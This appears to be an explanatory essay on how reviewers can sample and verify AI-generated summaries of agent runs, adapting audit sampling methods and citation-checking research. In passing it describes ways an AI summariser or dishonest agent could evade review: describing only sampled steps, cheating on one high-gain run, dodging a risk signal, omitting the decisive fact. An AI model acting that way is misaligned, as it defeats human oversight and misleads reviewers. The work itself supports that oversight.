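Auditors use the term *haphazard selection* when a person picks items without a structured method while trying to avoid conscious bias. Scrolling through a transcript and stopping here and there is an example, though many reviewers would call it random sampling. The AUASB considers haphazard selection unsuitable for statistical sampling because nobody knows each item's chance of being selected.

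Unconscious biases do affect haphazard samples. In *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population* (2001), Hall, Herron and colleagues had 142 people pick haphazard samples from two populations. According to the team's summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), the participants were final-year accounting students, and the populations were simulated sets of inventory bins and vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced which ones the students picked.

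Some experts had recommended making haphazard samples up to twice as large to compensate for selection bias. Hall and colleagues found that larger samples made no significant difference for one population and only a minor one for the other. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but people who tend to overlook certain items can go on overlooking them as they pick more.

*Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three later experiments in which people selected items from lists, a task closer to what a reviewer of AI runs does. Haphazard samples again differed from random ones. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people try to save effort, deliberately vary their choices and respond to how the entries look. Someone trying to vary their choices would tend to avoid neighbouring items, but about 88% of random samples of 20 from a list of 200 include at least one neighbouring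 pair.

None of these experiments used AI transcripts, but similar biases seem likely when people review them. A reviewer scrolling through a run will probably stop at long outputs and red error messages, and may avoid opening a sub-agent's book-length record.

### How to make a proper draw

Random sampling starts with a complete list of units. For agent runs, the list should include abandoned runs and the work of sub-agents, since anything missing from it can't be selected. An older PCAOB standard recommends a method that can select items from the entire period under audit, so a reviewer who wants to assess a week of runs shouldn't sample only Friday's.

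A random number generator should then choose the units. Taking every tenth step from a random starting point can also work, but the AUASB warns auditors to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the population. If an agent runs tests every tenth step, the sample will contain only tests or no tests.

The reviewer should draw the sample only after the summary is final. If the summariser has the sample in advance, it can describe those steps carefully and neglect the rest. The reviewer should also keep the version they checked. If the summariser rewrites the summary after the reviewer finds an error, the earlier check doesn't show that the new version is sound.

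Sometimes the reviewer can't open a selected unit, perhaps because its log is missing. Replacing it with another unit would give anyone with something to hide a reason to delete logs. Under the AUASB's rules, an auditor who can't test a selected item by the planned method or a suitable alternative must count it as an error. The auditor may replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque in a test of payment approvals.

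### The low yield of random checks

The main objection to random sampling is that it finds very few errors when errors are rare. If two of each week's 200 runs are bad, a reviewer who reads 20 a week finds one bad run every five weeks on average, after reading 40,000 steps. In that time, the reviewer approves about nine other bad runs without reading them. A reviewer who could guess well which runs are bad could find many more with the same amount of reading.

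Defenders of random sampling can reply that weekly samples accumulate. At 20 runs a week, the reviewer has read 1,000 runs after 50 weeks and found about ten bad ones. The estimated error rate is then about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If the first 15 weeks had turned up no bad runs, the reviewer could already say with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than about 1%.

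An estimate like this is useful because checking a tenth of a run and finding no errors barely changes the probability that the run is sound, so the team depends heavily on its initial estimate of that probability. It can get that estimate from a year of random samples, but not from the summaries themselves. Targeted checks can't easily replace random samples, because they select runs that aren't typical of the rest.

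The reply answers only part of the objection. Over those 50 weeks the reviewer still approves about 90 bad runs. The team learns how often this happens and can decide whether the rate is acceptable, but it doesn't learn which runs were bad.

### When the model or the task changes

Combining the weekly samples gives a fair estimate of the average error rate over the whole period, even if the rate changed during that time. The estimate applies to next week's summaries only if the process that produces them stays the same.

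Suppose the error rate is 0.5% for 40 weeks, and then a new summarising model raises it to 5% for the next ten. The average over the 50 weeks is 1.4%, which is correct for the whole period but far too low for current runs. The AUASB's rule about sampled groups applies here too, because runs summarised by the old model and runs summarised by the new one are separate groups.

The reviewer therefore has to start counting again whenever the model changes. If the first week's 20 runs contain no errors, the upper limit on the new model's error rate is still about 14%. If the team changes models every four weeks, it never has more than 80 runs from the same model, and the limit is about 3.7% even if none of them contain errors. With changes every 13 weeks, the limit can fall to about 1.1%. A change to the summariser's instructions can have the same effect as a new model, so the team should record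 the model and the instructions with each sample.

Random samples will reveal a large deterioration fairly quickly. At a 5% error rate, a week's sample of 20 runs has a 66% chance of including at least one bad run, and two weeks' samples have an 88% chance. A smaller change is much harder to detect. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of bad runs found in ten weeks rises from two to four, but the reviewer would find four or more about 13% of the time even if the rate had stayed at 1%.

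A change in the tasks can also raise the error rate, even if the summariser stays the same. Suppose 150 of the week's runs are coding tasks with an error rate of 0.5%, and 50 are research tasks with a rate of 2.5%. Together they average two bad runs a week. If the proportions reverse, the average doubles to four. A team that has recorded results for each type of task can calculate this increase in advance by applying the old rates to the new mix. However, separate rates take longer to measure. A 10% sample includes only five research runs a week, so it would take 60 weeks to read 300 of them. If the team adds a new type of task, it has no earlier results for it.

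A dishonest contractor can also change the process on purpose, by doing honest work for a year and then cheating on the one run where it gains the most. Fifty weeks of clean samples offer little protection against that. Whether the contractor cheats depends on the chance that the reviewer reads that run and on the penalty for being caught, which has to grow with the gain to deter cheating.

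## The case for sampling where the risk is highest

In the week with 150 coding runs and 50 research runs, each research run is five times as likely to be bad as a coding run. A random sample of 20 runs will typically include 15 coding runs, so the reviewer spends most of their time on the runs least likely to be bad. Taking all 20 from the research runs raises the chance of catching at least one of two bad runs from 19% to about 44%. The reading takes just as long, and the reviewer only needs to know each run's task type.

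Reviewers usually know something about which runs are likely to contain errors, and risk-targeted sampling uses that knowledge, while a plan that treats every run equally doesn't. If run i has a probability pᵢ of containing a decisive error, the expected number of bad runs in a sample is the sum of its pᵢ. A reviewer who reads 20 runs can therefore expect to find the most bad ones by choosing the 20 with the highest pᵢ. The reviewer doesn't need to know the probabilities, only which runs rank highest. If every run has the same pᵢ, any choice of 20 is equally good, so targeting helps only when some runs are more likely to contain errors than others and the reviewer has a way to predict which.

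### How auditors use what they know

According to paragraph 2 of the PCAOB's AS 2315, auditors often know that some accounts are more likely than others to contain misstatements, and they consider this when planning. They usually have no special knowledge about the other accounts they need to test, and sampling is especially useful for those.

Under paragraph 21, the auditor examines every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one that could by itself be wrong by the whole tolerable misstatement, and samples only from the rest. Under paragraph 22, the auditor can divide the rest into fairly similar groups and draw some items from each, which may reduce the number needed. Auditors commonly group items by recorded value or by the controls that the company applied when processing them. The AUASB's *ASA 530* gives the example of grouping unpaid customer balances by age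 when testing the allowance for doubtful accounts, because age can indicate a higher risk of misstatement.

A reviewer of agent runs can work in the same order. Suppose eight of the 200 runs changed live systems or deleted customer data, and the team can't accept an undetected error in any of them. Reading those eight in full takes 3,200 steps. The other 4,800 steps in the budget are enough to read 12 of the remaining 192 runs. The reviewer could group those 192 by type of task, or by whether an automated test confirmed the agent's result. Such a test is probably the closest equivalent to an auditor's control.

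Audit firms also require more evidence where they see more risk. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compares the methods of seven UK firms. The firms generally require 90–95% confidence for a balance with a significant risk of misstatement, 70% for a medium risk and 33–50% for a low one. Auditors can reach these levels by combining evidence from every source. If a sample were the only evidence and contained no errors, a rough calculation suggests that ruling out a 5% error rate would take 59 items at 95% confidence, 14 at 50% and eight at 33%.

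The FRC also found that audit teams using these methods cut their samples because they believed other procedures had already given them assurance, usually without explaining why. Some overestimated that assurance and tested too few items to reach a conclusion. A reviewer who skips runs because an automated test passed could easily make the same mistake.

### Likely errors and costly errors

The runs most likely to contain an error are not always the ones where an error would do the most damage. Suppose one run produced a research report and has a 4% chance of containing a decisive error, which would cost the team $5,000. Another run moved a customer database and has a 0.5% chance of containing a decisive error, which would cost $100,000. A reviewer trying to find errors should read the report run first, but one trying to prevent losses should start with the database run, because its expected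 loss is $500, compared with $200 for the report run.

Length matters as well. If Lᵢ is the loss from approving a bad run i and cᵢ is the number of steps it takes to read, a sensible ranking for preventing losses is

pᵢ × Lᵢ / cᵢ

With 400 steps in each run, reading the database run prevents $1.25 of expected loss per step, and reading the report run prevents $0.50. If the database run had 2,000 steps, reading it would prevent only $0.25 per step, and the reviewer would read the report run first. This assumes that the reviewer is equally good at recognising errors in both runs.

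A team can often judge the size of a possible loss more easily than the probability of an error. It knows before a run starts whether the agent has permission to delete data or spend money, but it has to estimate the probability from a risk signal, which may be poor. When nobody has tested the signal, it is therefore safer to choose runs by the size of the possible loss, although this will miss errors in runs that seemed harmless.

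### Monetary-unit sampling

Auditors use *monetary-unit sampling* to concentrate on large items while still selecting at random. They draw individual dollars and examine the items those dollars belong to, so an item recorded at $800 is more likely to be selected than one recorded at $100. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed what was apparently the first such plan with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University, and presented it to statisticians in 1963. Stringer wanted a method that would support a reasonable inference even when the sample contained no errors.

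The same work includes a hypothetical account with five items worth $2,000 in total. To sample four dollars from it, an auditor divides $2,000 by four to get an interval of $500, picks a random starting point in the first $500, and takes every 500th dollar from there.

| Item | Recorded value | Dollars it covers | Overstatement | Overstatement as a share of value | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
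| 1 | $300 | 1–300 | $30 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | $800 | 301–1,100 | $40 | 5% | 100% |
| 3 | $600 | 1,101–1,700 | $60 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | $200 | 1,701–1,900 | $50 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | $100 | 1,901–2,000 | $100 | 100% | 20% |

If the starting point is dollar 350, the auditor also draws dollars 850, 1,350 and 1,850. The first two belong to item 2, and the others to items 3 and 4. For each dollar, the auditor notes what share of its item's value is wrong, then adds up the shares and multiplies by the interval:

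$500 × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25) = $225

The true overstatement is $280. Other starting points give estimates from $150 to $600, but the average over all starting points is exactly $280. The auditor can sample large items more often without biasing the estimate, because the auditor knows each item's chance of selection and corrects for it. In practice, auditors examine items larger than the interval separately, since those are certain to be selected.

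This method suits accounts for two reasons. An item's recorded value limits how much it can be overstated, so a $100 item can be overstated by at most $100. Larger items are also more likely to contain errors. In the 55 sets of receivables, the median error rate was 2.4% when the researchers counted items and 4.0% when they counted dollars. At those rates, 50 independent draws would include at least one error 70% of the time if the auditor drew items and 87% of the time if the auditor drew dollars.

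Summaries have no recorded values, so the reviewer needs a substitute. For a whole run, it could be the payment due on approval or the loss if the approval is a mistake. For a claim, it could be how much the verdict depends on that claim. For a step, it could be what the step was able to change, so that deleting a file or editing a scoring script counts for more than listing a folder. The reviewer could also use length, but the longest records don't necessarily carry the most risk. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, sampling tokens instead of steps would direct 89% of the draws to the sub-agents' records, which contain most of the text.

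Suppose ten steps in a 400-step run changed something outside the agent's own workspace. A reviewer with time for 40 steps could read all ten and draw 30 of the other 390 at random. Each of those 390 then has a 7.7% chance of being read, down from 10% if all 40 were drawn at random. If each decisive error is visible in only one step, this plan catches more of them on average than random sampling does, as long as more than 2.5% of them are visible in the ten steps.

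Value-weighted selection is much weaker when the recorded value is too low. An item recorded at zero can never be selected, and an understated item is less likely to be selected than it should be. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling and Other Means of Testing* (2006) recommended the method particularly for finding overstatements. The National Academies' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* lists similar weaknesses in a related family of sampling plans, which treat overstatements and understatements unequally and can't handle units with no dollar value.

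Both problems apply to summaries. A one-line claim can reverse a verdict, so its length doesn't limit the damage it can do. And if the reviewer bases the weights on the summary, any step the summary leaves out gets a weight of zero, so the check can never find the omission. The reviewer should base the weights on the source instead and give every step at least a small weight.

### The gain from a good risk signal

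The value of a risk signal depends on its *capture rate*, r, which is the share of all decisive errors that fall in the units it selects. If the reviewer reads the 20 runs that a signal ranks highest, each bad run is outside the selection with probability 1 − r. The chance of catching at least one of the two bad runs is therefore about

1 − (1 − r)²

A random tenth of the runs contains a tenth of the bad ones on average, so a signal with r = 0.1 is no better than random selection. The last column of this table shows how many runs the reviewer would have to draw at random to have the same chance of catching at least one bad run.

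| Capture rate of the top 20 | Catches at least one | Catches both | Bad runs approved in 50 weeks | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% | 90 | 20 runs |
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% | 75 | 50 runs |
| 0.4 | 64% | 16% | 60 | 80 runs |
| 0.6 | 84% | 36% | 40 | 120 runs |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% | 20 | 160 runs |

With a capture rate of 0.6, reading the 20 highest-risk runs finds as many bad runs as reading 120 at random, which would take six weeks. The reviewer reads about 6,700 steps for each bad run found, compared with 40,000 under random sampling.

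The unread runs also become safer to approve. At the start of the week, each run has a 99% chance of being sound. If the top 20 include 60% of the bad runs, the other 180 contain 0.8 bad runs on average, so each has about a 99.6% chance of being sound. That is just enough for the team that needs 99.5% to approve a run. The top 20 would have to include at least 55% of the bad runs to meet that threshold.

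The formula assumes that the signal captures each bad run independently. If the same fault caused both errors, the signal may well flag both runs or neither, in which case a capture rate of 0.6 gives only a 60% chance of catching either one.

A signal can also be worse than chance. If it flags failed commands, but the decisive errors are in runs that seemed to go smoothly, r could be close to zero. The same could happen if a contractor knows what the signal detects and keeps it out of dishonest runs. Random sampling has a 19% chance wherever the bad runs are, while a targeted sample's chance could be lower.

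### What hand-picked runs leave unknown

The reviewer can't learn the capture rate, r, by reading only the top 20 runs. Suppose one of those 20 is bad. If r is 0.6, the best estimate is about 1.7 bad runs in the whole week, with fewer than one unread. If r is 0.1, the estimate is ten, with nine unread. These estimates call for very different decisions about the other 180 runs.

A reviewer who reads only flagged runs will find errors only in flagged runs. Even after a year, the signal may appear to flag every run that contains an error, because the reviewer has never checked the others.

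Auditing standards limit what auditors can conclude from items they select deliberately. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lets auditors select specific items because they are suspicious, unusual or especially prone to risk, or have a history of error. But it doesn't count this as sampling, and auditors can't project the results to the whole population. According to the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence*, the Australian version of the international standard ISA 500, testing selected items is often efficient but "does not provide audit evidence concerning the remainder of the population". Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000 and so gets no evidence about the smaller sales.

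The international wording may change. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised) Audit Evidence* (2026), from the board that writes the international standards, is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

This limitation is more serious for agent runs than for accounts. An auditor who has tested the items that make up 90% of an account's value knows that the rest can be overstated by at most the remaining 10%. But reading the 20 riskiest of 200 runs doesn't set a maximum on the damage that the other 180 could do.

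These rules allow hand-picking. Under its 2006 standard, the AUASB expected auditors who tested hand-picked items to consider how to get enough evidence about the rest, if the rest was large enough to matter. A reviewer who targets the risky runs likewise needs a way to get enough evidence about the others.

### Random draws within risk groups

The solution is to sort the runs into groups by the signal, then draw at random within each group. Statisticians call the groups *strata* and the method *stratified sampling*. The reviewer can read a much larger share of the high-risk group than of the others, as long as they draw some runs at random from every group.

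Suppose group h contains nₕ runs, of which the reviewer reads bₕ and finds xₕ bad ones. The weighting works as it did for long and short runs, so the estimated number of bad runs in the group is xₕ × nₕ/bₕ. As the AUASB instructs auditors to do with misstatements, the reviewer makes a separate projection for each group and then combines them:

estimated bad runs = sum over all groups of (nₕ / bₕ) × xₕ

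The estimate is correct on average because each bad run contributes an average of one to it. A bad run in group h has a bₕ/nₕ chance of being selected, and it adds nₕ/bₕ to the estimate if the reviewer draws it and nothing otherwise. Adding up these average contributions gives the true number of bad runs. This holds even if the signal is poor, because the signal only determines which group each run belongs to, while the random draw determines the probabilities.

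For example, if a signal marks 40 of the 200 runs as high-risk and 160 as low-risk, and the reviewer reads ten from each group, each high-risk run in the sample represents four runs and each low-risk run represents 16. If the reviewer finds two bad runs in the high-risk sample and none in the low-risk one, the estimate is 2 × 4 + 0 × 16 = 8 bad runs, or 4% of the total. Without the weights, the reviewer would count two bad runs out of 20 and estimate an error rate of 10%.

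The next table shows how this plan performs when ten of the 200 runs are bad, depending on how well the signal sorts them. The standard deviation measures how far the weighted estimate typically falls from the true number.

| Where the ten bad runs are | Average weighted estimate | Average unweighted estimate | Standard deviation of the weighted estimate | Chance of reading at least one bad run |
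|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight high-risk, two low-risk | 10 | 21 | 7.0 | 93% |
| Two high-risk, eight low-risk (no better than chance) | 10 | 10 | 11.0 | 67% |
| All ten low-risk | 10 | 6 | 11.9 | 49% |
| Simple random sample of 20, no groups | 10 | 10 | 9.3 | 66% |

The weighted estimate averages ten in every case, so even a misleading signal doesn't bias it. Compared with simple random sampling, a good signal makes the estimate more precise and the reviewer far more likely to find a bad run. A useless signal makes the estimate somewhat less precise but barely affects the chance of finding a bad run. A misleading signal reduces both precision and the chance of finding a bad run.

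The same formula covers high-stakes runs. The reviewer reads all of them in full, so each represents only itself and has a weight of one. The PCAOB has auditors do the equivalent calculation with money. If an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements, the projected overstatement for the population is $60,000. The auditor then adds any misstatements found in the items examined in full.

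The reviewer has to assign runs to groups before drawing the sample, with each run in only one group. A low-risk run that turns out to be bad has to stay in the low-risk group, because moving it to the high-risk group would cut its weight from 16 to 4 and make the estimate too low. The reviewer also needs strong evidence before dismissing the run as a fluke. The AUASB lets auditors treat an error in a sample as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made them highly certain that it doesn't affect the rest of the population.

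This reply to the objection is valid, but one week of checks gives little assurance about the low-risk group. Ten clean runs out of 160 can't rule out 40 bad ones with 95% confidence. After 50 weeks the reviewer has read 500 low-risk runs, and if all of them were sound, the upper limit on the group's error rate falls to about 0.6%.

Those draws also let the reviewer estimate the signal's capture rate. Suppose in 50 weeks the reviewer finds 15 bad runs among the high-risk draws and two among the low-risk ones. The estimates are 15 × 4 = 60 bad runs in the high-risk group and 2 × 16 = 32 in the low-risk group, so the 40 runs that the signal flags each week contain about 65% of the bad ones. If the reviewer had found one more bad run among the low-risk draws, the estimate would be 56%.

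## The case for checking the cited passages

A reviewer who opens a step, either at random or because a signal flagged its run, still has to work out which claim in the summary, if any, the step relates to. If the summary links each claim to its source, the reviewer can instead pick an important claim and go straight to the passage that should support it.

In the 200-run example, each claim cites three steps, so a reviewer who reads 40 steps of a run can check 13 of its 25 claims. Suppose each of the two bad runs has one false claim, and the steps cited for that claim show that it is false. A reviewer who picks 13 claims at random has a 52% chance of checking the false one, while a reviewer who reads 40 random steps has a 10% chance of reading any particular step. Checking cited steps instead of random ones therefore raises the chance of catching at least one of the two bad runs from 19%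 to 77%.

The reviewer can often do better than picking claims at random, because they know which claims the verdict depends on. If approval depends on five claims, checking those five takes 15 steps per run, or 3,000 steps for all 200 runs, and leaves 5,000 steps for other reading.

The check is also easy to repeat. Two reviewers who disagree about a claim can open the same three steps and find out why.

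These figures apply only to distortions, because a check that starts from the summary will usually miss an omission.

### How to check a claim

The reviewer starts by splitting the summary into claims, because a sentence can be partly right. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Hurricane Harvey intensified rapidly over unusually warm water and reached Texas as a Category 5 hurricane. The source news reports support the part about warm water but put the storm at Category 4. A reviewer who judged the whole sentence at once could easily approve it because the first half is correct. Each claim should also keep any hedging, since "the agent reported that the test passed" is a different claim from "the test passed".

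The reviewer then has to match each claim to its citation. A citation at the end of a paragraph might cover only the last sentence or the whole paragraph. The software in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. A reviewer can choose a different rule but should apply it consistently.

Next, the reviewer opens the cited span and compares it with every part of the claim, including names, numbers and conditions. Sometimes the evidence is in two places. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the album "Telos" was by a band formed in New York City. One sentence attributes the album to Forevermore and another states that the band formed in Indianapolis, so the reviewer needs both to refute the claim.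 The reviewer should therefore read all the cited passages together, without filling gaps from memory.

The reviewer then reads some of the surrounding text. No fixed amount is right, but for an agent run it makes sense to read the steps that led to the result and to search for later steps that involve the same file or test.

Finally, the reviewer records the result. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs an AI judge to mark each citation as supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material or not cited. A source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial, and failure to open a source does not count as contradiction. The judge separately records whether the claim is true, because another source may confirm a claim that the original citation doesn't support. The judge also states what the result makes more or less justified. Someone approving agent runs would therefore note whether the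 result would change the verdict.

Scoring rules can be much more lenient than this. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) defines *citation precision* so that a citation passes if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence. The separate *claim coverage* score requires the sources to support every claim. A citation that supports the claim about Harvey's warm water would pass on precision even though the sentence gives the wrong storm category.

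### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Visible from the span alone? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The span does not exist | Yes, when the reader tries to open it | Look it up, which software can do |
| The span does not support the claim | Yes | Compare the span with the claim |
| The span supports the claim only out of context | No | Read the surrounding text |
| The model attached the span after writing the claim, and did not use it to produce the claim | No | Change the source and run the model again |

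A cited passage can support a claim when taken out of context. Suppose an agent runs a test 12 times and passes once. The summary claims that the test passed and cites the successful step. The step is real and supports the claim, but a reader who opens only that step won't learn about the 11 failures. A longer run gives the summariser more steps to choose from, so it is more likely that one will seem to support a misleading claim.

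A model may also write a claim first and then look for a passage that fits it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. A citation can be correct without being faithful, and reading the cited passage won't reveal whether the model relied on it.

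Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model a question and five retrieved passages, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

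The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly were no more faithful overall.

Wallat and colleagues reported unfaithful rates of up to 57%, but without a control in which nothing was planted. Khan and Bhuyan found that such a control can matter a lot. They tested passages that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the passage again 79–90% of the time when they planted words in it and every time when they planted nothing, so the high rate with planted words is not by itself evidence of post-rationalization.

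Their test is still indirect. It shows that a few matching words can move a citation to a different passage, which suggests that the model sometimes picks citations by resemblance. It doesn't prove that the original passage played no part in the answer.

For most claims, a reviewer can tolerate an unfaithful citation. If the log shows that the agent deleted a table, a claim that it did so is correct, however the summariser found the step. Faithfulness matters when the claim is about why the agent did something. For example, a summary might state that the agent rejected a dataset because of the errors listed in step 112. Even if step 112 does list errors, the agent could have rejected the dataset for another reason.

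### How often citations hold up

*Evaluating verifiability in generative search engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) studied the citations of AI search engines when these products were new. They have changed a great deal since then, but more recent measurements still show many citations that don't support the claims they are attached to.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) put 303 questions to nine publicly available search and research systems and used a language model to judge whether each source supported each statement. Among the research tools, which search at length and write a report, the share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 50% for Gemini to 79% for GPT-5, although the paper's text reports only 40% for Gemini. The share for GPT-5's ordinary web search was 31%. The language model's judgments agreed only moderately with those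 of human annotators, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks.

Checking citations can also miss claims that have none. In Perplexity's research mode, 58% of citations supported the statements they were attached to, but there was only about one citation for every five statements. According to the same judge, 97.5% of its relevant statements were not supported by any source it listed.

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions in 2026. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the facts attributed to them. Seeing that a link opens a relevant page therefore tells a reader little about whether the claim is right.

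When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload, though models that search longer may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Their rule for assigning citations may also lower the scores, because it links sources to sentences that the citations may not have been meant to cover.

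Partial support is common too. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines 4,649 citations by three models answering open biomedical questions, all to papers or records that exist. The cited work fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. A second judge model put the wrong-paper figure at 10.6%. How good these results look depends mostly on how one counts partial support.

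A model's citations are much more reliable when it has access to the source. *MagTrace* (2026) checked citations in models' answers to questions about the magnetic order of materials. To pass, a cited paper had to exist, be eligible and support the claim. Only 42.5% of citations passed when the model answered from memory, compared with 81.2% after one search and 86.7% for a full research agent. Among the citations from memory whose abstracts the judge could read, 17% led to an abstract that contradicted the claim, and software that checks only whether a paper exists would accept all of these.

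Models can also exaggerate what a paper covers even when they are given the paper. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a test in which six systems were given papers and judged how closely each matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 errors but also rejected three of the 12 correct claims. With so few claims, the true error rate is very uncertain.

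None of these projects measured citations to steps in an agent's trajectory. A summariser with the full log can't cite a dead web page and doesn't have to answer from memory, so its citations may be better than the ones these projects measured. But a very long log could cause the same kind of trouble as a long search.

Even a much lower failure rate would create a lot of work. A reviewer who checks 13 claims in each of 200 runs a week makes 2,600 checks. If one in ten fails, the reviewer has 260 failures to consider, though only two runs contain a decisive error. The failures may not help identify those two runs. In *OpenBioRQ*, citing the wrong paper had no detectable association with whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether each failure would change the verdict, and can set most of them aside.

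### Whether links help readers

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often didn't check sources behind clickable links. It also cites other work in which people engaged more with evidence shown on the page itself, for example under a dropdown button.

Unopened citations can even do harm, because they make an answer look more reliable. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that adding citations significantly increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers. The results were more encouraging in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where sources made participants more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. In that study, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the model when its sources contradicted its answer, but participants also wrote that the mere presence of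 sources made an answer more credible.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of showing the evidence. They had 162 people judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

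| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught, estimated | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The estimates in the last row follow from the two rows above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But people with the AI explanation accepted far too many answers, including most of the wrong ones, which matters much more than overall accuracy to a reviewer looking for rare errors. Readers of the paragraphs took 28% less time per judgment with no clear loss of accuracy, but they rejected an estimated 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for readers of the full article.

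Short extracts may work less well for complicated claims. When answers summarised or listed several points, participants given the full article did better than those given the AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than those given the extracted paragraphs, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and the researchers had instructed the model that wrote the explanations to justify the answers. Professional reviewers with a more sceptical assistant might do better.

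Highlighting carries a similar risk. In *HoT* (2025), a model tags the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. These highlights cut the time people took to judge an answer from about 62 seconds to 47, but made them more likely to accept it. People who saw the highlights recognised wrong answers only about 55% of the time.

Ranking the evidence can also help. Alt and colleagues order the available sentences so that readers see enough evidence to decide as early as possible, and can keep reading if they have doubts. In a small user study, people given ranked evidence read fewer sentences and made more accurate decisions than people given a fixed selection.

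On this evidence, a summary tool should show the cited text next to the claim, make it easy to open the surrounding text, and leave the judgment to the reader. The time savings are modest. At 33 seconds each, 2,600 checks would still take almost 24 hours. Steps in an agent's log are also probably harder to read than a news article.

### Tools for checking summaries

Farzi and colleagues' deposition tool lets a lawyer click a citation and jump to the supporting lines. It also rates each citation for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In the life insurance example, it marks the citation as accurate and covered but insufficient, which a single pass-or-fail mark would not show. However, a language model produces these ratings. Farzi and colleagues present the tool as a prototype and report no user test, so it is unknown whether lawyers would catch more errors with it.

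Xu and colleagues' tool, Summary Verification Space (SVS), checks summaries of multiple documents. It splits each summary sentence into claims, retrieves source sentences that may be relevant to each claim, and has a language model label the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. The reader can open a label to see the model's reasons and the highlighted passages in their original documents.

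Xu and colleagues tested SVS with 18 participants and collections of 60 documents. The participants completed ten tasks with each of three layouts: a plain list of documents, a map arranged by relevance to the summary, and a map arranged by topic. With either map they averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 6.3 for the list. The relevance map also cut the average time from 12.3 minutes to 8.2.

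But all three layouts had the same labels and links to evidence, so the experiment shows the value of the maps, not the links. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as identifying the topics in a collection. The layout made little difference on the three tasks about whether the documents supported or contradicted the summary.

Pilditch and colleagues built Transect to link each event and activity label for an agent run to the turns it came from. Reviewers can use these links to check another model's summary of a run, but the links start from Transect's own labels, so reviewers still have to match those labels to the summary's claims.

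### Showing what no claim cites

The most serious objection to checking citations is that it can create false confidence. A reviewer who checks five citations and finds them all correct will probably trust the summary more, even though the check provides almost no evidence about what the summary leaves out. A summariser could exploit this by citing every harmless fact correctly and omitting the one that matters.

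The best reply is that software can use the same links to show the reviewer every step the claims don't cite. In the example, it would mark at least 325 of a run's 400 steps as uncited. A reviewer might then notice that no claim cites anything between steps 210 and 300, and ask what the agent was doing in those steps.

Xu and colleagues show how this could work with a collection of 30 business articles and 30 science articles. When SVS places the summary's sentences on the topic map, they cluster around the business articles. A group of 26 documents about dark matter and hypersonic engines has no summary sentences near it, which suggests that the summary largely ignores a major topic. A reader who checked only the summary's citations could have found them all correct.

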